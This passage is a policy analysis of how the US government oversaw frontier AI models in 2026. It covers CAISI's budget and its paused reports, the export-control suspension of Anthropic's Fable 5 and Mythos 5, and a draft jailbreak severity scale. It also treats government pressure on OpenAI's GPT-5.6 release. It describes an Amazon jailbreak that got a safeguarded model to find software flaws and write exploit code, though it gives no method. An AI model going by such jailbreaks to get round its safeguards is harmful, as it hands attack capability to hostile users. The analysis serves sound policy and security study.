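CAISI's budget has been reported as both $10 million and $15 million, and both figures are right. Congress appropriated $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. The centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its annual total to about $15 million. The loan predates Lutnick's reorganisation, and its official purpose is narrower than CAISI's current mission.

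The Institute for Progress reached its figure of $84 million a year by listing the tasks that the AI Action Plan and Lutnick gave the centre and estimating the staff each would need. The largest item is $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards. Running the evaluations and monitoring the field would cost $13.7 million, sharing the results and working with industry and foreign standards bodies $10.2 million, and recruiting frontier expertise $3.5 million. The remaining $32 million or so would pay for computing, contractors, managers and support staff. The estimate is rough, in part because it assumes the same high federal salary for everyone, which the institute concedes is too much for administrators and too little for senior researchers.

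The institute thinks CAISI could do a minimal version of the job for $26 million a year, running basic tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, in a request it prepared before Mythos. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a more ambitious centre that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus at least $155 million to set up.

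These estimates come from people who want a bigger CAISI, but the officials responsible for it also think it is short of money. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the House hearing in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" and had trouble competing with private salaries. Obernolte's bill to give CAISI a basis in law provides $20 million, but he said the centre would eventually need close to $100 million a year. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

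More money alone would not make the test results public. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish again "to the extent possible". In his letter, included in Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he supports the NSA's part in the order but argues that open findings help the whole research field. He notes that CAISI's published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

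The pause was still in force in November, three months after the White House declared the framework complete. Officials could reply that implementation had not finished, but the process had no public end date, which made the pause hard to tell apart from a ban.

CAISI's position within government changed over the same months. Transformer attributes the dismissal of CAISI's director, Collin Burns, partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. The three senior officials due to move to the White House were to report to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to the story Reuters relayed. In the same story, a White House official mentioned coordination problems. The Associated Press account of informal reporting to the White House, carried by ABC News on 8 November, relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current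 staff from repercussions.

Some critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought a small office closer to the president might get more attention and money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI. It said in a statement that Trump had established the Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science and technology advisers and would ensure continued American leadership.

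No published evidence shows that officials have changed a CAISI finding, but outsiders would now have little chance of noticing if they did. When the centre published its reports, other researchers could compare its results with their own and ask about any discrepancy. It now publishes no reports and has no permanent director, so its independence depends on the people it answers to choosing not to interfere.

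### The British comparison

The UK's AI Security Institute is the closest foreign equivalent to CAISI. Like CAISI, it has no direct regulatory powers, so it cannot block a release. The American developers whose models it tests take part voluntarily. It has nearly six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer.

The British institute's work is easier to see than CAISI's. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, a document that describes how they tested it and what they found. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws privately or in classified form.

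The British institute is fairly close to politicians. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. Transformer suggests that such ties give it influence across government. Closeness to the White House therefore need not ruin CAISI's testing. But the British institute also publishes findings, which CAISI no longer does.

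The June order could affect the British institute too. In August it was unclear whether foreign governments could be among the "trusted partners" with early access to covered models. If they cannot, a developer that joins the American scheme may find it harder to give British testers the same early access.

### How the testing measures up

CAISI's agreements and the June order both meet the regulation test's requirement of a safety aim. Protecting against cyberattacks is a safety aim even when officials call it national security, though the order's aim is narrow.

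Neither CAISI's agreements nor the order sets a standard for how safe a model must be before release. The order's threshold determines only which models the government would like to see, and developers could not prepare for it because it is secret.

Coverage is uneven. The five companies with CAISI agreements include most of the leading developers, so the practical gap among closed models may be modest. The framework's exclusion of open models is a much larger gap, and it is built into the scheme. A company that refuses to take part breaks no rule and faces no penalty, so both measures also fail on compulsion and consequences. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, disagrees about compulsion. He told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. He may be right about the pressure companies feel, but proving it would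 take evidence that a developer could not safely refuse, which the text of the order cannot provide.

The testing does best on independent verification. CAISI's staff do not work for the developers, they often see models without safeguards, and they can draw on classified expertise that no private auditor has. California's SB 53 provides no comparable verification. However, CAISI checks what a model can do, not whether a company has followed a rule. The White House's growing control does not make the testers less independent of the companies, unless officials use it on the companies' behalf.

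The measures are weakest on giving reasons and allowing appeals. The NSA's director does not have to publish a reason for deciding whether a model is covered, and neither the order nor the leaked parts of the framework give developers a way to contest the decision. These gaps matter more because the scheme is less voluntary in practice than on paper.

The effect of voluntary testing on developers' behaviour is harder to judge. Forlini reports that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before Mythos 5 and Fable 5 returned to the market. The government had already imposed export controls by then, so these changes cannot be attributed to voluntary testing. CAISI may well have persuaded companies to fix flaws quietly during some of its more than 40 evaluations, but since June 2026 it has published nothing that would let outsiders check.

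## Export-control law used to withdraw a model

Trump's Commerce Secretary used existing export-control law to force two AI models off the market ten days after Trump signed an order that could not itself be used to require clearance of AI models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The controls lasted 18 days and relied on an interpretation of the law that the Commerce Department had never applied before.

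### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that, according to Fortune (2026), stop it from answering certain queries, including some about cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before launch.

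Officials already distrusted Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over that firm a couple of weeks before the shutdown. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company cut the firm off without any such threat. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

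Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak while testing Fable 5, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call he had scheduled for another purpose. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy described the jailbreak to Bessent that day, but also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

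The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a "national security threat" without explaining it.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. (Chatham House dates the suspension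 a day later, but Anthropic announced it on 12 June.)

Lutnick's order did not formally ban Americans from using the models, so it was poorly suited to a flaw that people of any nationality could exploit. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital lost access.

### What the jailbreak achieved

Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Security teams often use such code, called a proof of concept, to understand and repair a flaw, but attackers can use it too.

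Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including the company's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. Every model Anthropic tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had not exposed any capability unique to Mythos.

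Anthropic says it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous one is less likely to slip through, and that it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request within that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. Anthropic considers Amazon's finding minor and says nobody has found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

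Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with the report and that the model had done ordinary defensive work. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

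If weaker models can reproduce the results in Amazon's report, those results gave an attacker little that was new. But Anthropic's comparison does not show how much more a determined user might have got out of Fable 5 with the same technique, which officials would have needed to know.

### Two accounts of the dispute

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the administration's account on X on Saturday 13 June. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that this allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly"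 (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*).

Anthropic denies that the flaw was grave. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says the company's opening position was that it would do nothing because the issue was not real, while a source close to Anthropic says it never refused to resolve the matter. Both sources could be describing the same conversations, if Anthropic declined to take the model down but was willing to keep looking at the flaw. Anthropic built a fix over the following two weeks or so, but on the Friday afternoon, with 90 minutes to act, it could probably have satisfied the officials only by switching the model off.

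The company also told Axios that the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. A source close to the company had earlier said only that Anthropic told officials about the launch several times and they did not object. Neither version would have protected the company legally, because no approval procedure existed. If the source's weaker version is right, officials still knew the launch date and let the release go ahead.

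The administration gave reasons besides the jailbreak. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Another told Axios that rival models were not a threat because they did not reach Mythos's level. These reasons can all be true at once, but they call for different remedies, since patching the jailbreak would not harden government computers.

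Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes a deeper disagreement about when a government should restrict a model. On an incremental-risk view, similar to the one Anthropic argued for, it should act only if the model gives an adversary something not available elsewhere. On a capability-based view, a dangerous ability justifies control even if other models have it, partly because nobody can recall an ability once it has spread. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the second view too easily. But if the administration held that view, it would have had to explain why models that could reproduce Amazon's results stayed on sale. The official's remark about a Mythos bar partly answers this, but no one published the bar.

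In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied the decision was based on a phone call and said it came from the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said CAISI was responsible for that work. Transformer reports that CAISI had little influence on the decision. The government has published no evaluation that would show whether Kessler's account is correct.

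Amazon's part is also hard to interpret. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so a shutdown of Anthropic's best models was against its financial interest. But it also develops AI models that compete with Claude. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to export controls. He said other developers' models worried him too, which is some evidence that he did not want Anthropic singled out.

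Some people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. The suspicion grew when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were completely unrelated, but officials also complained to Axios at length about the company's attitude. One source said that, short of a jailbreak-proof model, the solution might be an "attitude fix" after which everyone felt "safe, secure and happy".

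### How the letter worked in law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. BIS applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. It usually controls an item by adding it to a list, and companies then need a licence to send it to certain places or people. No entry in force covered a model like Fable 5. The Biden administration had added model weights to the list in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025, saying it stifled American innovation.

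An is-informed letter avoids the list, and BIS sends it privately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it writes a public rule. Commerce had not previously used one to cut off every foreigner in the world.

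Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user, or be put to such a use, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Section 4817(b)(1) of the act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

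The controls covered four kinds of transaction, which HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists:

- sending or taking a model out of the United States
- sending it from one foreign country to another
- transferring it within a foreign country
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States, which is a deemed export

A foreign person here means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The deemed-export rule therefore applied to some of Anthropic's engineers in the United States. Rozenshtein points out that such a rule could bar the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. Anthropic would have had to apply to BIS for individual licences to resume any of these transactions.

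Neither provision fits the order well. Section 744.22 deals with military intelligence in named countries, but Lutnick also applied it to Canadians and Britons. Commerce could reply that intelligence services operate through front companies elsewhere. Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of foreign military use a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for a licence requirement on every foreign person, regardless of country or use.

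In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they said section 4817 requires, before treating the models as an emerging technology. Kessler later told the committee that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters do not need one. His answer may be right about section 744.22, but it does not address the separate process that the members say section 4817 requires.

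### Whether using a model over the internet is an export

Anthropic's customers use Fable 5 by sending prompts to computers that Anthropic controls and getting answers back, without receiving a copy of the model. Lutnick's order could lawfully cover them only if such access counts as exporting the model.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote his analysis before the letter became public. He called the legal framework "facially plausible", unlike the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation, which he considers legally dubious. But he did not conclude that the whole ban was lawful. He considered three things Commerce might be trying to control: the model's weights, its outputs, and any access to it.

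Export law fits the weights best, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A control on weights would apply to foreign employees with access to them but would not affect customers, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

Whether the regulations cover a model's outputs is a harder question. They define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items. If a controlled item is a tool for cyberattacks, an answer that helps someone build one might count as technology. This theory comes closest to what officials said they feared. The strength of Anthropic's safeguards was in dispute, and unless they were so weak that only a complete ban could keep dangerous answers from foreigners, the theory would justify only a much narrower order than Lutnick's.

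Rozenshtein thought it far from clear that using a model remotely is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after Bloomberg published the letter, argues that it probably is not. Under the regulations, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. BIS said in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

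The essay also anticipates the government's best reply, which is that access to a model may amount to a release if it lets someone extract the model's abilities. A rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this to Claude. The essay compares distillation to working backwards from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, to the source code that a programmer wrote. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison isn't exact, since a distilled model can be valuable without being a faithful copy, but it shows that the rules do not normally treat extraction that takes a lot of work as a transfer.

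The essay also rejects the argument about outputs, because Lutnick named the models rather than particular answers and did not identify any controlled items that the answers would help build. It adds that Anthropic might have qualified for an exception for software already in wide circulation.

BIS's past advice also counts against the order. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The bill suggests that many legislators thought the bureau lacked this power, although a bill that only one chamber has passed is weak evidence of what existing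 law means.

The government's position had some support among export lawyers. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, notes that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and describes a frontier model as exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good argument for controlling the model, but it does not show that answering a customer's question transfers the model to the customer. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also raise free-speech problems, because courts have treated published code as protected speech. On balance, the order looks defensible as applied to foreign staff who could access the weights, but doubtful as applied to ordinary users.

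Legion LegalTech, a start-up that had built its litigation software on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and violated a contractual right to use the model. Legion, which has employees in Canada, asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). There is no known ruling. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so there was no longer an order in force for the court to strike down.

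### How Anthropic got its models back

Senior Anthropic technical staff reached Washington by 14 June, but the first talks ended two days later without agreement. On 26 June Lutnick partly gave way. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that he wrote that adequate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic could now supply that model without a licence to the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access.

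Fable 5 stayed blocked for four more days. The government first released the model with fewer safeguards, to users it had approved, and held back the model whose safeguards it had complained about. That order makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the models.

On 30 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic that he recorded in his letter. The company would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols and standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic published a fuller list of its own the same day:

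- For models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them run tests before broad release.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, tell the government about them and share the new safeguards for testing. It will also send officials its threat reports before publication and join the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order created.
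- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will work with officials and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic says this list combines existing work with new proposals, so not all of it is a concession. The detailed terms are not public, so it is unclear how much of the list the government required. Anthropic calls the industry standard voluntary, but Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or if the company fails to keep its promises to him. He gave no criteria for that decision and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

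Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Some law firms' accounts of the settlement mention the tests, but CAISI, whose public reports were on pause, has made no known statement about them. If Anthropic has described CAISI's view correctly, that view is awkward for the administration, because it also applies to the original safeguards, which were in place when another part of the same department imposed the controls.

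### A scale for judging jailbreaks

The dispute was partly about severity, which the industry had no agreed way to measure. Anthropic is therefore working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a draft scale that scores a jailbreak on four criteria. Spencer Fane compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws.

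| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can already do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even an expert |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

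The first two criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to cripple banks or power grids, Anthropic promises to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It has also set up a programme for researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5.

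The draft published on 30 June did not explain how to combine the four scores, or what total would justify withdrawing a model. Because the capability gain criterion compares a jailbreak with what is already available, the scale largely builds in Anthropic's incremental-risk view in the argument that Hoefer describes. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on that criterion. A jailbreak would also score lower each year as other models caught up, even if it could still do as much harm. A government with a capability-based view might reasonably want a fifth criterion for the absolute danger of what a jailbreak unlocks.

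### The letter as regulation

Under the regulation test, Lutnick's letter is almost the opposite of voluntary testing. Compliance was mandatory, with criminal and civil penalties for a breach. The letter also had a safety aim, at least on its face, since officials wanted to keep a powerful hacking tool from hostile users.

The government had stated no standard in advance, so Anthropic could not have known before 12 June what a model had to withstand to stay on the market. The company thinks that a rule barring any model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. The letter also applied to only one developer. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at Kessler's hearing that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

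Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control on any model that has them, using a holding category already in the regulations. The doubts about remote access would remain. Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler called the controls on Anthropic's models a step towards objective, government-wide standards. At the same hearing, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

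The June order left export controls intact, so R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* overstates the legal point when it calls the directive the compulsory clearance regime that the order had disclaimed. But Kessler did link export controls to the order. He told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the path in the order. Because he is the official who runs export controls, his remark is better evidence of pressure behind the voluntary scheme than anything in the order's text.

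Independent verification partly succeeded. Anthropic says CAISI tested the repaired safeguards before the models became available again, but outsiders cannot see the results or the standard CAISI used.

The letter is weak on reasons and appeals. Lutnick named a category of risk without giving the facts behind it, and the four House members had to ask what evidence he had, who had evaluated the models and what would get the controls lifted. A developer can sue, but a company losing access to its customers in the meantime has a strong incentive to negotiate instead, as Anthropic did.

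Anthropic responded to the letter by shutting down both models in less than five hours. The new classifier is a more lasting change to its safeguards, though Anthropic says it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

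## Official requests that companies may lawfully refuse

Less than two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, the administration got OpenAI to hold back its next model by asking, without issuing an order. Such a request is informal pressure. It has no legal force, but the company may suspect that refusing would bring trouble. Officials often ask businesses for things, and most of these requests are harmless. It is hard to tell when a request has become a threat, and American courts have worked on that problem for more than sixty years.

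### Persuasion and coercion in law

In the leading case, Rhode Island's Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth sent distributors of paperback books lists of titles it considered objectionable for readers under 18, among them *Peyton Place*. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone, but in its notices it asked for "cooperation", reminded distributors of its duty to recommend prosecutions, and mentioned that the police had the lists too. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 notices, and a police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done. Silverstein collected the unsold copies from shops and returned them to the publishers to avoid being taken to court.

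In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this system of informal censorship was unconstitutional. Although the commission lacked formal power, Justice William Brennan called its work "a form of effective state regulation" that made criminal trials largely unnecessary and so removed their safeguards. He did not rule out private consultations in which officials genuinely want to help a business obey the law. Justice John Harlan dissented, partly because a distributor who disagreed with the commission could ignore it and wait for a court to decide.

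In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle to a regulator with much more power. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, had offered to overlook unrelated infractions at Lloyd's of London if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously let the NRA's claim proceed. An offer to overlook infractions can be as coercive as a threat, because the test is whether an official's conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as threatening adverse government action in order to punish or suppress speech.

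Several appeals courts use four factors to distinguish persuasion from coercion: the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. No single factor is decisive, and the Congressional Research Service notes that courts do not always find the distinction clear.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion (FindLaw, 2024) that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, because governments coerce people whenever they enforce the law. The coercion must also censor someone's speech or punish someone for it. An AI developer that proved officials had threatened it would still have to show that releasing a model is protected speech, which is unsettled, or that the officials were retaliating for something it had said. Even a plausible claim may fail,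 as an appeals court dismissed the NRA's suit in 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

### The opposition to wider access to Mythos Preview

The administration pressed Anthropic informally before it used export controls. On 29 April 2026 an administration official told Bloomberg that the White House opposed the company's plan to give roughly 70 companies and organisations access to Mythos Preview, and had told Anthropic so. The official's statement, reported in Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, confirmed a story the Wall Street Journal had broken earlier that day. *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in The Star, gives the Journal's figure as 120 companies. Both figures could be right if adding these 70 would have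 brought the total to about 120.

Security was an obvious reason to object. Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. But the Journal's unnamed sources gave another reason, that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more users without making the model less useful to the government. This is a customer's worry about supply and has little to do with whether the 70 organisations could be trusted.

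No law gave the White House a say in who could use Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but the administration opposed giving more organisations access. "Compute is not a constraint," an Anthropic spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding that the company was in "collaborative conversations" with the government about letting more organisations in. By June the administration had reportedly approved a list of 111, so its opposition had either softened or turned into bargaining over which organisations to include.

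### The GPT-5.6 release

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

The request, from the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, became public on Thursday 25 June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, not because officials had decided to intervene more in general. Altman had also talked on Wednesday to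 Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

Altman told his staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", The Information first reported. He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

The preview opened on 26 June to about 20 companies. OpenAI sent officials the names and the officials gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. The company's public wording was milder than Altman's memo. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI did not disclose the partners' names or what kinds of organisation they were, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, so nobody outside could check whether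 officials had chosen well.

OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary, but said such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. It had agreed because it thought cooperating was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

OpenAI did not consider Sol as dangerous as the request might suggest. The model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. But when OpenAI tested it on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the parts of an attack without assembling a complete one by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", the highest level in its risk framework.

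CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI announced the release date that night and released all three versions to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

The White House maintained that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said. The official added, citing the order of 2 June, that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

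OpenAI could lawfully have refused the officials' requests, but it is hard to accept that its compliance was voluntary in practice. The company had wanted a wider launch, officials asked for a narrower one and reviewed the customer list, and OpenAI waited until they were satisfied. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself said it had received a green light.

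In an interview published by CNBC (2026), Altman called the experience "a very productive process" and said the government's technical ability had impressed him. Officials would find a problem, and OpenAI would either fix it or explain why it thought the behaviour was good. He said the company "made many changes" but did not name any. He supported government testing if it was "understandable, fair, quick", and expected the next round to go more smoothly.

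### How the request compares with the courts' factors

The evidence is mixed on whether the GPT-5.6 request was persuasion or coercion. Nobody has published the request, so its tone is unknown. The evidence for persuasion is that nobody has reported an official threatening OpenAI, and OpenAI did not say it felt threatened.

Lutnick's authority, however, suggests coercion. The two White House offices had no power over the model, but Lutnick's export controls on Anthropic were still in force when he spoke to Altman. Under *Vullo*, an official's power affects how a listener would understand a request, and Altman would have been aware of Lutnick's. Altman's later praise is weak evidence that he felt free to refuse, since a company that expects to bring its next model to the same officials has good reason to be polite about them.

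On this evidence, the government very likely pressured the company, but coercion is unproven. A court would want to know what Lutnick said on the 24 June call. Techopedia, a weaker source than Axios, describes the call as a warning. If that is accurate, the evidence of coercion is stronger.

### Why a company might comply

A company can find it cheaper to comply even if it thinks officials will probably do nothing. Suppose that each day without a general release costs the developer the same amount, which can be called one unit. A 13-day delay, like OpenAI's, costs 13 units. Suppose also that refusing carries a probability *p* of a forced shutdown lasting 18 days, like Anthropic's, at *k* units a day. The expected cost of refusing is then 18 × *k* × *p*, and accepting the delay is cheaper when

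*p* > 13 / (18*k*).

If a shutdown costs the same per day as a delay, *k* is 1, and the developer should accept the delay only if it estimates the chance of a shutdown at more than about 72 percent. If a shutdown costs twice as much per day, the threshold falls to about 36 percent.

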